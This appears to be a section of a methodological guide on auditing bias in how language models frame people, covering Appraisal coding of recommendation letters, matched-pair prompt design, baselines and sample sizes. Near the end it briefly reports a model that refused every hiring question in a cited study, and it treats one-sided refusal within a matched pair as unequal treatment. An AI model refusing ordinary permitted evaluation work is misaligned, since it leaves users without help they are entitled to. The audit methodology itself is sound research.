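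Later researchers have tested these distinctions. *Language patterns and ATTITUDE*, a study of large text collections, argues that analysts need to consider the kind of evaluative word and the kind of target separately. A follow-up, *Language patterns and ATTITUDE revisited*, found that the grammatical patterns around adjectives support the division into three types. But Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, consider the test sentences inadequate for precise coding by either people or software.

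In recommendation letters, similar praise can fall into different categories. "She is an excellent communicator" is Judgement, while "Her communication skills are excellent" is Appreciation, though both tell a hiring committee the same thing. An auditor who counted only Judgement would miss the second compliment. The simplest remedy is to give the target its own column in the coding sheet and allow a second code. Martin and White point out that praise for an analysis also implies praise for the analyst, so the coder can enter the second sentence as Appreciation that invokes capacity. A second code also works for "I am proud to have trained her", which states the writer's feeling and implies a good opinion of the trainee.

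### Engagement

Engagement is about how a text treats the possibility that someone might disagree. Here is one claim put in six ways.

| Move | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Acknowledges no other view | She led the trial. |
| Entertain | Opens room by presenting the claim as one possibility | She appears to have led the trial. |
| Attribute | Opens room by giving the claim to someone else | According to her supervisor, she led the trial. |
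| Deny | Closes room by rejecting a claim | She did not lead the trial. |
| Counter | Closes room by overriding an expectation | Although she was the youngest member, she led the trial. |
| Proclaim | Closes room by putting authority behind the claim | There can be no doubt that she led the trial. |

Writers can distance themselves from a reported claim, as in "She claims to have led the trial", or endorse it, as in "The records show that she led the trial". Martin and White count endorsement as a form of proclaiming.

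A denial rejects a view but also brings it to mind. "I have no concerns about her honesty" is favourable, yet a reader may wonder who raised the subject. A bare assertion can hide an evaluation in a presupposition. A writer who mentions "her recovery from a difficult start" assumes that the start was difficult without arguing for it.

Entertaining also covers more than doubt. Martin and White include "I am convinced that she led the trial", because it presents the claim as the writer's own conviction and so allows that others may hold a different one. They also discuss a newspaper column that called a speech "probably" the most immature and irresponsible ever given by a British prime minister. The columnist clearly thought the speech was bad, and used "probably" only to make room for readers who could think of a worse one. According to Martin and White, a modal word is more likely to suggest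 uncertain knowledge when the claim is factual, so a coder should note which claim the hedge applies to.

### Graduation

Graduation has two parts, force and focus. Force is how intense a quality is, how vigorous an action is, or how large an amount is. Focus is how well something fits its category. A writer can sharpen the focus ("a true scholar") or soften it ("a scholar of sorts").

Writers can raise force by adding a separate word ("very good"), repeating words, or choosing a stronger word. Martin and White place "competent", "good" and "brilliant" on one scale of praise for a player. An auditor who searched only for intensifiers such as "very" would find nothing in "He is an outstanding scientist", because the intensity is part of the adjective.

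Softening a compliment is different from lowering its force. Martin and White suggest that writers soften praise ("kind of marvellous") when they expect the praise itself to put the reader off, for instance by sounding smug. In a reference letter, "something of a leader" would probably make a reader wonder what the candidate lacked.

### Inscribed and invoked evaluation

Writers inscribe an evaluation when they use an evaluative word, such as "gifted", and invoke one when they lead readers to infer it. Invoked evaluation varies in how much freedom it leaves the reader. A metaphor such as "She was the engine of the laboratory" leaves little. A vivid verb or a sign of surprise, as in "She even ran the analyses herself", leaves more. A plain fact, such as "She led the trial", leaves the most.

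Invoked evaluation can make up a large share of the total. Martin and White coded a passage from Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News* and listed 25 inscribed evaluations. A second pass added 15 invoked ones and two swear words. In *Invoking attitude*, Hood and Martin describe indirect evaluation as an especially important way for academic writers to win readers over, and they examine Graduation's role in it. "She has already published two articles" and "She has published only two articles" report the same fact without a word of praise or criticism, but "already" and "only" imply different judgments of it.

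Invoked evaluation matters most for subtle framing, because every statement may be true and none needs to sound like an opinion. Two letters could use identical adjectives but report different facts, and a count of evaluative words would show no difference between them.

The drawback is that coders have to interpret. Having two published articles suggests capacity in a doctoral student and perhaps a lack of it in a senior professor. Sikorskii and Carrio-Pastor (2025) note in *Enhancing LLM Interpretation of Appraisals in Spanish Digital Discourse* that "traditional" may be praise in conservative Spanish political debate and criticism in progressive debate. Martin and White advise analysts to state the position they read from. The codebook for a set of reference letters might specify that coders read as a hiring committee member who knows the field and the candidate's career stage.

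Context within the text also helps. Martin and White describe how explicit evaluations affect the way readers interpret the neutral wording around them. In Adam's letter, "outstanding scientist" follows the two facts about the trial and confirms that they are meant as signs of talent.

### Adam and Anna, phrase by phrase

The table applies the scheme to the two invented letters. All the Attitude in it is positive.

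| Phrase | Attitude | Inscribed or invoked | Engagement | Graduation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam:** "led the trial" | Judgement of Adam: capacity | Invoked | Bare assertion | None |
| "published it in two leading journals" | Judgement of Adam: capacity | Invoked | Bare assertion | None |
| "leading" | Appreciation of the journals: valuation | Inscribed | Bare assertion | High force |
| "outstanding scientist" | Judgement of Adam: capacity | Inscribed | Bare assertion | High force |
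| **Anna:** "worked hard on the trial" | Judgement of Anna: tenacity | Inscribed | Bare assertion | Raised force ("hard") |
| "appears" | None | None | Entertain | None |
| "well liked by her colleagues" | Colleagues' Affect: happiness | Inscribed | Entertain, because of "appears" | Slightly raised force ("well") |
| the same phrase | Judgement of Anna: propriety | Invoked | Entertain, because of "appears" | None |
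| **Both:** "I recommend him/her without hesitation" | Writer's Affect: security | Inscribed | Deny ("without") | High force |

Some of these codes are debatable. Being well liked could suggest social skill, which is closer to capacity than to propriety. The code in the last row depends on a convention. *Investigating gender variations of using attitude choices in letters of recommendations* (Alotaibi, 2023) counted both "I am pleased" and "I strongly recommend" as Affect. Offers of recommendation appeared in 61 of the 80 letters studied, so they account for at least a third of the 183 instances of Affect. Such formulas give little information about a candidate, so an auditor may prefer to code them separately. Here they are the same in both letters and don't affect the comparison.

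The coded profile shows several differences between Adam's and Anna's letters that a positive or negative label would miss. Counting inscribed evaluations would miss them too, since each letter has two, excluding the closing line. Adam's letter has three signs of capacity and Anna's has none. Her only direct Judgement is about effort. The compliment about her personality comes from other people's feelings, and the writer hedges it, whereas in Adam's letter the writer personally vouches for everything.

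A real letter can have a similar profile. Corwin's *Handout 4.4*, a piece of teaching material, contains a short letter adapted from Trix and Psenka's article. The writer recommends a doctor for a clinical assistant professorship, and every evaluation is positive. He calls her "a very good internist and endocrinologist" and "a good clinical teacher", and describes her as honest, reliable, considerate and "of highest moral quality". The strongest wording describes her propriety, while the wording for her capacity is only "good" and "very good". He does not evaluate her research and says only that she worked in research with him for one year.

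### Where the letter categories fit

The categories from the letter studies translate fairly well, but some of them depend on information that the scheme does not record.

| Letter category | Appraisal coding | What the coding leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grindstone word | Positive tenacity | Whether the letter also praises ability |
| Standout word | Usually positive capacity at high force | Whether such praise is routine in the field |
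| Open criticism | Negative Judgement, often at lowered force ("somewhat challenging") | How serious the fault is for this job |
| Hedge | Entertain, applied to positive Attitude | Whether the writer was in a position to know |
| Potentially negative comment | Inscribed positive and invoked negative Judgement | Whether readers actually draw the negative inference |
| Faint praise | Positive Attitude at low force or with a narrow scope | How much praise readers expect |
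| Unexplained comment | Often no Attitude, only a fact taken for granted | The missing explanation |
| Irrelevancy | Any Attitude, such as affection for the candidate | That the remark is irrelevant |
| Letter of minimal assurance | None | Everything that is missing |

Neither agentic nor communal words correspond to a single Appraisal category. In Martin and White's lists, the communal words "kind" and "tactful" fall under propriety and veracity, and the agentic word "confident" falls under Affect. A separate column for the agentic and communal labels would let a coder compare results with the older studies.

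The codebook should also separate hedged predictions from hedged observations, although both count as entertaining. *Telling by omission*, a study of 114 letters for applicants to an English PhD programme, found consistent patterns in how writers use modal verbs to hedge predictions. A prediction such as "She should do well in your programme" is uncertain by nature, so hedging it is less likely to raise doubt than hedging something the writer has observed, such as whether the candidate works well with others.

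Criticism is also often indirect. Hyon (2011), in *Evaluation in Tenure and Promotion Letters*, found that writers sometimes criticised colleagues openly but usually softened their criticism. A coder who recorded only whether Attitude was negative would not distinguish softened criticism from blunt criticism, so coding Graduation and Engagement is useful here too.

The scheme's largest gap is that it can't record omissions, because coders can only label phrases that are in the text. Penn State's *The Role of Criticism*, a guide for people who write recommendation letters, describes omission as one of the loudest ways some writers criticise, or seem to. No phrase in Anna's profile is coded as capacity, but coders can only tell that the model left something out by comparing the profile with her CV. The scheme also ignores order, so an achievement in the first sentence gets the same code as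 one in the last.

### Other schemes

Ken Hyland, a linguist who studies academic writing, offers a simpler alternative. His category of stance includes more than taking a side. It covers hedges, boosters such as "clearly", attitude markers such as "remarkably", and references to the writer. Hyland also uses the term "engagement", but for the ways a writer addresses the reader, including questions and asides. Both belong to metadiscourse, his term for language that guides readers through a text and shows the writer's relationship to them and to the content. Researchers can search for many of these features with word lists. Such a search would find "appears" in Anna's letter, but Hyland's scheme has no separate categories for praise of talent and praise of effort.

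The Linguistic Category Model, which the social psychologists Gün Semin and Klaus Fiedler published in 1988, measures how abstract a description is. Its categories run from verbs for concrete actions ("call"), through verbs that interpret an action ("help") and verbs for states ("admire"), to adjectives ("honest"). More abstract wording suggests a more lasting quality, a difference that Appraisal codes don't capture. "He is an outstanding scientist" describes what Adam is, while "worked hard on the trial" describes what Anna did on one occasion. Both "worked hard on the trial" and "Anna is hardworking" count as tenacity, but only the second suggests a permanent trait.

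Social psychologists also sort impressions of people and groups by warmth and competence. This scheme has only two dimensions, so it is quick to code, and it is easy to relate to research on stereotypes. It is too coarse to show whether a model praises women for effort and men for talent, because "hardworking" and "brilliant" can both count as competence.

Connotation frames, from computational linguistics, record what a verb implies about the people involved. Hannah Rashkin and colleagues introduced them in 2016 for features such as the writer's sympathy towards each participant, and Maarten Sap and colleagues added power and agency in 2017. Such a lexicon can show that "led" gives Adam more authority than "worked" gives Anna, though neither verb is evaluative. It does not cover achievements whose significance depends on knowledge of a field, such as publishing in a leading journal.

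### What studies using Appraisal have found

Studies that apply Appraisal to recommendation letters confirm that Judgement is the category to subdivide. *Attitudinal Meaning in Letters of Recommendation Written by Some Lecturers* (Kyei and Afful, 2021) found that Judgement was the dominant category in 35 letters from a Ghanaian university. In Alotaibi's 80 letters for students in Saudi Arabia, Judgement occurred 35.3 times per 1,000 words, compared with 20.5 for Appreciation and 16.5 for Affect. Alotaibi also summarises a study by Maskara and colleagues (2014), in which British and Indian letters used Judgement equally often, but the Indian letters contained more Affect and the British letters more Appreciation.

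Alotaibi compared letters by the gender of the writer, not the candidate. Men used Judgement more often than women, at 39 instances per 1,000 words compared with 32.4. Alotaibi calls this difference significant, but a simple test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.07. That test treats compliments in the same letter as independent, and correcting for this would probably raise the p-value.

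Alotaibi also concludes that men preferred words for capacity and women preferred words for tenacity. Women used "hard-working" 22 times and men 14 times, but the women's letters were longer, so the rates are closer, at 3.5 and 2.9 per 1,000 words. The rates differ more for "dedicated" (1.9 for women and 0.6 for men) and "best" (0.2 for women and 2.0 for men). However, Alotaibi lists "excellent" among the capacity words that men preferred, although women used it to describe candidates six times and men three times. The analysis does not control for the candidate's gender either, so the women's preference for tenacity words could come from the students they were writing about.

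Research on model-written text has mostly compared it with human writing. In *Tone, engagement, and positioning in EFL writing feedback*, Alshehri (2026) collected comments by 30 teachers and by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on 20 essays by English learners.

| Attitude in the feedback | Teachers (14,923 words) | GPT-4 (5,070 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | 51 (7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Judgement | 27 (3%) | 11 (6%) |
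| Appreciation | 706 (90%) | 162 (94%) |
| Total | 784 | 173 |

The percentages look similar, but the teachers evaluated more often, about 53 times per 1,000 words compared with 34 for GPT-4. They also wrote things like "I really like" and "I was impressed". GPT-4 never did, though its feedback would have contained about 17 such expressions at the teachers' rate. Alshehri told GPT-4 to put constructive criticism between two positive comments, so the difference may reflect that prompt as much as the model.

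For Engagement, *Engagement strategies in human-written and AI-generated academic essays* compares 40 essays by ChatGPT with 40 by university students. The students more often made room for other views, and also more often restricted that room, so ChatGPT's essays probably relied more on bare assertion. Counting only hedges could have made ChatGPT seem more confident, but its essays also contained fewer denials, concessions and emphatic claims. *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* reports a broadly similar pattern using Hyland's version of engagement. Across 145 essays from each source, ChatGPT addressed its readers less often than students did and used particularly few questions and personal asides.

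In persuasive writing, the model's evaluations were more explicit. *Emerging Trends in the Register of Persuasion Considering Appraisal in English* (Zanfei, 2024) analysed 36 short texts by Claude 3 Opus on social and political claims. Earlier research had found that persuasive writers increasingly prefer invoked (implied) evaluation. Claude mostly did not follow this trend, and its evaluative wording tended towards extremes. But Zanfei chose texts that had changed readers' minds in an earlier experiment, and the research on human writers covered genres such as luxury advertisements and EU documents. The selection or the genre could explain the difference.

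All of these models are now dated. More importantly, the studies compare models with human writers, while an audit of framing has to compare how a model writes about different people. A model could use half as much Affect as a human writer and still write about every candidate in the same way.

### How many categories to use

The full scheme takes a lot of work to apply. Attitude alone has 48 codes (12 × 2 × 2), because it covers four kinds of Affect, five of Judgement and three of Appreciation, each positive or negative and inscribed or invoked. Most of these codes will be rare in any one genre. GPT-4's feedback in Alshehri's study contained only 11 Judgements, or about two for each of the five subtypes. Testing all 48 codes would also make false positives likely. Fuoli's *A stepwise method for annotating appraisal* describes a procedure for making manual coding more reliable and easier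 to replicate, but following it also takes time.

Coding with the full Appraisal framework is worth the effort when the auditor does not yet know where a difference might lie, as in a new genre or a first look at a new model, or wants to explain a few important texts in detail. For a large audit, a sensible approach is to code perhaps 30 to 50 pairs in full, choose the categories that matter, and then apply only those to new pairs. Using new pairs avoids testing a pattern on the texts that suggested it.

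For reference letters, six categories would capture most of what separates Adam's letter from Anna's:

- ability or achievement, with a note of whether the letter states it or only reports a fact that implies it;
- effort and reliability;
- kindness and getting on with others;
- praise that the writer hedges or attributes to someone else;
- praise at high force;
- criticism, whether inscribed or invoked.

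A phrase can belong to more than one of these categories, and the comparison with the CV is still a separate task. Other genres need different categories. In summaries of a political dispute, for example, capacity and tenacity matter less than doubts about one side's motives (propriety), descriptions of its arguments as weak (valuation), or the use of "claims" for one side and "points out" for the other (attribute and proclaim).

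Keeping only the three main types of Attitude is a less useful way to save effort. Imamovic and colleagues did this in a study of TED talks, where coders classified whole sentences using the three types plus labels for ambiguous and uncertain cases. That suited their purpose of comparing human coders with language models. In an audit of letters, coders would label both "He is an outstanding scientist" and "She worked hard on the trial" as positive Judgement, losing the difference between talent and effort.

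## Designing prompts and comparisons that isolate framing

The Appraisal codes describe how Adam's and Anna's letters differ, but only the design of the prompts can show that the name caused the difference. In a matched pair, the prompts differ in only one feature, so a consistent difference between the outputs should come from that feature. Labour economists tested employers in the same way. They sent out résumés that were identical except for the names, and those with White-sounding names received more call-backs than those with Black-sounding names, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts.

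Matched pairs are cheaper to run on language models than on employers. But details of wording unrelated to gender or race also affect a model's output, so an auditor has to control more than the name.

### Choosing the task

The task should require an assessment and be something people ask models to write, such as a reference, a performance review, a biography, an explanation of a conflict or a summary of a dispute. Direct questions about stereotypes work less well. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two widely cited tests detected almost nothing, because the models nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal". When the models had to choose between equal candidates for a job, they mostly favoured women, and they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions.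 The same models still followed gender stereotypes in free writing, so an auditor who used only the hiring question would have reported the opposite bias from one who used only free writing.

*Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short tests with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for English learners. The short tests were no better than chance at identifying which of seven models was least biased in the writing tasks.

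Even a realistic task can fail to produce a useful measurement. One of Guey's ten tests counted agentic and communal words in reference letters. The differences in individual letters were large, but they went in opposite directions and mostly cancelled out. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which half of the test's items the researchers used.

The prompt should ask for an assessment without suggesting what the assessment should be. *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (2024) describes essay prompts on topics such as why one group is better than another at running startups. It avoids asking why one group founds more startups, since that question may have a factual answer. These prompts are suitable for testing whether a model goes along with a biased premise, but less suitable for measuring framing, because the user has already supplied the evaluation.

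### Choosing what to vary

A name in a prompt can belong to the person being written about or to the user making the request. Adam and Anna are candidates, so changing the name tests how the model writes about people. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) instead uses matched prompts to compare the advice that different users receive once the model has agreed to answer. A model could be even-handed in how it describes people but not in how it advises users, or the reverse.

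Names are only one way to signal a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled a user's race by first name, dialect, earlier chat history or an explicit label, and used all of these except dialect for gender. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice in which the right answer did not depend on either attribute. For each attribute, at least two cues pointed clearly in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. A single cue disagreed with the direction given by the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

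Results from names seldom differed from the majority result, but names were weak signals. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users with typically Black names, it answered "Black" only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. If changing the name doesn't change the output, the model may not have associated the name with the group. Names also suggest age and social class, so an auditor should use many names per group, add a second cue such as pronouns, and report the results for each cue separately.

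In some languages, a swap has to change several words. "Engineer" in Spanish is *ingeniero* for a man and *ingeniera* for a woman, so starting a sentence with "she" determines which form follows. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) deals with this by having the model choose between complete pairs, "he" with *ingeniero* or "she" with *ingeniera*.

Other features are harder to swap without changing relevant facts. A degree from a famous university may be real evidence about a candidate, so a stronger letter for its graduate is not necessarily unfair. The two sides of a real political dispute have done different things, so Anthropic's paired prompts on politics are only approximately matched. An auditor can match prompts more closely by inventing a dispute, such as one between two towns over a reservoir, and swapping the towns' names while keeping every action the same.

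The auditor also has to decide whether to include a CV in the prompt. With a CV, the model has the same facts for both letters, and the auditor can check each letter for omissions. The CV should contain more than will fit in the letter, including evidence of talent, effort and collegiality, so that the model has to choose what to include. Without a CV, the model invents the achievements, and a weak letter may accurately describe a weak invented career. That can reveal a stereotype, but it doesn't show that the model describes the same record unevenly. Wan and colleagues used both kinds of prompt in their 2023 study of model-written letters.

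### Choosing the baseline

"Uneven" always means uneven compared with something. The main options answer different questions.

| Baseline | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The paired case | Whether the model treats the same record differently | It misses faults that both texts share. |
| The same prompt again, or a paraphrase of it | How much outputs differ for unrelated reasons | It says nothing about fairness by itself. |
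| Other models | Whether a pattern is unusual | All the models may share it. |
| Human text | Whether the model departs from existing practice | Human writers may be biased, and their subjects' records differ. |
| A written standard, such as a list of achievements every letter must mention | Whether a single text falls short | Someone has to justify the standard. |

The paired case best suits a claim about uneven framing, but it needs the second row as a control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls the simplest control a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should show no difference. An auditor could compare two batches of letters for Anna, and then compare Anna's letters with Emma's.

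A test of framing needs a paraphrase as a control, because rerunning the same prompt doesn't show how much rewording alone changes a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. They also re-examined an earlier study of medical triage that had altered either the patient's gender or the style of the text. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect was larger than the random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase has to alter about as much text as the swap does, because more rewording can change more answers. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded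 text rose from 5% to 60%.

This objection is weaker when the differences have a consistent direction, because there is no particular reason to expect a paraphrase to favour men or women. Yang and colleagues also swapped the gender in biographies of professors and nurses. Making the subject female lowered the odds that a model assigned to "professor" by about 40%, although the odds were usually so lopsided that its final answer stayed the same. An auditor should therefore subtract Anna's result from Adam's in every pair and average the differences, instead of counting how many pairs differ. Yang's most sensitive measures rely on the model's probabilities for each possible answer, which have no useful equivalent for a whole letter, so audits of letters need more pairs to compensate.

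### Fixing the settings

Both prompts in a pair need the same system prompt, since an instruction to be warm or brief could widen or narrow the difference in framing between the responses. Tonneau and colleagues note that results from a developer's API may not match what users of the finished product see. An auditor who tests a model without the product's system prompt should therefore limit any claims to the model as tested.

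Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses when it picks words. Setting it to zero makes outputs more repeatable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing so just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a model chooses between a hedged and an unhedged phrase, and hedges 60% of the time for Anna and 40% for Adam. At zero it would always pick the likelier phrase, so it would hedge every time for Anna and never for Adam. If the rates were 40% and 20%, it would never hedge for either, and the measured gap would be zero.

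In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used each provider's default settings, which are what users normally get. The same temperature also affects different models differently, and some providers restrict which settings can be changed. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) could not set the temperature for OpenAI's o4-mini in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*.

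Reasoning step by step before answering can also affect a model's answers. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. It is unknown whether reasoning also hides uneven praise, but an auditor can test this by running the pairs with reasoning on and off.

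*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that using more items, prompts and repeats reduces random error but cannot show what the results would be at another temperature or with another scoring method. The auditor has to try the alternatives and report each result.

Whether to fix the length of the letters needs a deliberate decision, because longer letters have more room for both praise and doubt raisers. Asking for 200 words makes counts comparable but removes a difference that may matter, since most of the letters of minimal assurance in Trix and Psenka's study were very short. A reasonable compromise is to leave the length open in the main run, report both counts per letter and rates per 1,000 words, and repeat part of the audit with a fixed length.

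### Wording the request

How users phrase a request can affect the output more than a name does. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One used features that earlier research associates with women, such as hedges, tag questions, "we" and expressive adjectives. The other was more direct, which the same research associates with men. They then compared the responses of four models.

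The style associated with women generally led to plainer and less formal texts, most clearly in emails and job applications. GPT-4's responses did not differ significantly in politeness or how confident they sounded. In a second experiment, Van Koevering and Field also told the model to sign off with a common male or female name. The name had no significant effect on any measure. In job applications, the style changed the average readability score by about 3.6 points on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, while the name changed it by about 0.2.

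Names may still cause harm in reference letters, because the name in the experiment belonged to the sender, and the researchers measured how complex the language was, not what it praised. Human raters also found the rewrites in the style associated with men more realistic than the others, scoring them 4.33 out of 5 against 3.35. Some rewrites changed the task. In one original request, a student wants help writing an email to a professor about a grade. One rewrite asks for guidance on how to write it, while the other only says that the student needs to send it. Part of the effect may therefore come from unrealistic or altered requests.

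An audit of framing should keep the request identical within each pair and repeat each pair with several phrasings. Requests from real users, like those behind the IssueBench templates, are better than phrasings the auditor makes up.

Whether a question is phrased positively or negatively also affects the results. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight fairly small models with both versions of the same questions. On the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, negative questions produced about twice as much bias on average, and up to four times as much in some categories. On a test of harmful responses, the positive versions produced worse results. In a third test, of yes-or-no decisions, changing the wording sometimes reversed which group a model favoured. An audit of performance reviews could ask for strengths in one set of prompts and areas for improvement in another, and keep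 the results separate.

### Symmetry Decomposition Evaluation

Explanations of social conflicts are harder to compare than letters, because the two sides' situations may differ in ways that justify different explanations. Han (2026) proposes Symmetry Decomposition Evaluation for such cases in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*. The method tests for "stance-bearing asymmetry", where a model distributes blame, context, legitimacy or the benefit of the doubt unevenly across paired cases. Despite the word "stance", this is evaluative framing, since the model need not openly take a side.

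In one pair of prompts, Han asks why others might judge that a woman, or a man, lacks emotional control in a workplace conflict. The model's explanation for the woman is the stereotype that women are too emotional, while its explanation for the man is his own behaviour, such as a raised voice.

Han writes three versions of each case.

| Version | What the pair compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Two group labels | A Black or a White employee whom colleagues repeatedly interrupt in meetings |
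| Structural | Two roles, without group labels | A role with little default authority, or one with ordinary authority |
| Conditional | The two labels again, with evidence added | The same employees, with evidence for or against weaker authority |

If the answers differ only when the labels are present, the labels probably caused the difference. If they still differ in the structural version, the model may be responding to the unequal authority, which could justify different explanations.

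Each family has nine prompts: two surface, two structural, four conditional (each label with supporting and with contrary evidence) and one about the general principle. The main test has 32 families, or 288 prompts, on subjects such as hiring, promotion, parental leave and security screening. In 12 families on GPT-5.1 and 11 on the smaller GPT-5-mini, a surface difference weakened in the other versions, so the surface comparison alone would have overstated the difference. Han classes the remaining 20 and 21 families as stable, but these include families with little difference in any version, so not all of them are confirmed asymmetries.

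Han scored the GPT-5.1 answers in three ways, all using judge models. Higher numbers mean a larger average difference between the two sides.

| Scoring method | Surface | Structural | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older overall score | 0.938 | 0.531 | 0.578 |
| A score based on listed features, such as who has agency | 0.656 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
| A direct comparison of the two answers | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.516 |

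When the labels are removed, the difference shrinks on the older score and grows on the other two. The method is supposed to show whether the labels cause the difference, but here the answer depends on the judge's instructions.

The count of 12 families is also hard to reconcile with the feature-based scores, Han's main measure. Each counted family needed a surface score of at least 2, so the average across all 32 families should be at least 0.75 if no score is negative, but the reported average is 0.656. The count would be compatible with the older score's average of 0.938.

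A second reader independently reviewed 20 selected cases. The two readers broadly agreed in eight, including two where the first reader had found little difference between the answers. In six, they disagreed about whether there was an asymmetry or how strong it was. In the other six, a score for the difference between two answers missed the main pattern. For example, the model answered yes when asked whether people should defend a policy of recruiting more women, and no when asked whether men should call it reverse discrimination, but both answers support the policy.

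Han, the sole author, presents this small prototype as a diagnostic tool, not as an estimate of how common such asymmetries are. The main test used one response per prompt. If an auditor selects families because one response scored high, the next score will tend to be lower by chance, so some of the weakening may be noise. Han drew the structural descriptions from a partly AI-generated list with citations, but nobody independently checked whether each one accurately describes society. Rewording the structural prompts in eight families changed the score in two of them on GPT-5.1 and in one on GPT-5-mini.

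The three versions are still useful for other genres. An auditor who finds that a model hedges about Anna could replace her name with "the candidate", then add a sentence to the CV confirming that she designed the trial. If the hedge persists in both cases, her name is unlikely to be the reason.

### How many outputs to collect

The number of outputs depends mainly on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for each arm (all the letters for women, for instance) is

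n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. Suppose a model used doubt raisers as often as Trix and Psenka's letter writers did, in 24% of letters for women and 12% of letters for men. The auditor would need

7.84 × (0.1824 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0144 ≈ 157 letters per arm.

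If the rates were 14% and 12%, the number would be

7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 4,430 letters per arm.

Detecting a gap one sixth as large requires about 28 times as many letters. Two people could read 314 letters in a few days, but probably not 8,860, so an audit for small gaps depends on automated coding.

Two common adjustments change the required sample size. Testing six categories instead of one, with a standard correction for the number of tests, raises it from 157 to about 242. Pairing the two letters from each CV lowers it to about 112 pairs for a single category if the letters have a correlation of 0.3. Miller recommends analysing the differences within pairs for this reason.

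### Why repeats don't replace new prompts

These figures assume that every letter in an arm comes from a different CV. Researchers who requested 157 letters for each name from one CV would learn little about other candidates. Haase and colleagues note that psychologists call this mistake of treating a few examples as if they represented all possible ones the "fixed-effect fallacy".

The design effect, again with a correlation of 0.3 between letters from the same CV, gives these requirements.

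| Letters per CV | CVs needed | Letters per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 157 |
| 5 | 70 | 350 |
| 20 | 53 | 1,060 |
| Unlimited | 48 | Unlimited |

The table treats the arms as separate. If both arms use the same CVs, fewer may be enough, because this removes the effect of some CVs attracting more hedges whoever the candidate is. The gap between the arms can still vary from one CV to another. For example, if the model hedges about Anna only when her CV shows a career break, the auditor needs CVs with and without one.

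Measurements on other tasks suggest that the value of repeats varies. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs, success or failure, on about 80% of the problems, and the median correlation between runs was 0.744. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Prose is probably less repeatable than code. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times with each of ten prompts. Differences between repeats accounted for 11% of the variation in the originality of the ideas and 34% of the variation in their number. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the correlation in a pilot with two or three runs per prompt, then spending most of the budget on new prompts.

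The prompts also have to differ in substance. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions but counted each question, not each paraphrase, as one independent observation. An auditor who generates 157 CVs from three templates likewise does not have 157 independent observations. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual statistical corrections become unreliable when a test draws on only a few sources, and that a single source gives no information about how much sources differ. In one reading-comprehension test that Miller examined, accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers always to report the number of groups and the correlation within them.

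### Fixing the categories in advance

Kaplan chose categories from one set of outputs and tested them on another. In a trial run covering seven dispositions, two showed the clearest shifts. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions.

Guey and colleagues set their scoring rules before they scored anything. In their data on age bias, the tests at first seemed to rank the same models as worse, but this agreement disappeared when the researchers applied their rules about which tests to include.

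A written plan for an audit of letters should include the main categories, the expected direction of each difference, the smallest gap that would matter and a rule for handling refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every hiring question in Guey's study, so the researchers left it out of the rankings. In a matched design, a model might write Adam's letter and refuse to write Anna's. The auditor has to drop that pair from the analysis of wording but should count it separately, because refusing for only one of two otherwise identical candidates is itself unequal treatment.

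## Coding by hand and measuring agreement between coders

Once an auditor has a set of letters and a list of categories, someone has to decide which phrases belong in which category. Even if software will do most of the coding later, the auditor needs some hand-coded letters to check it against. Two careful people often code the same letter differently, so the auditor also has to measure how closely they agree.

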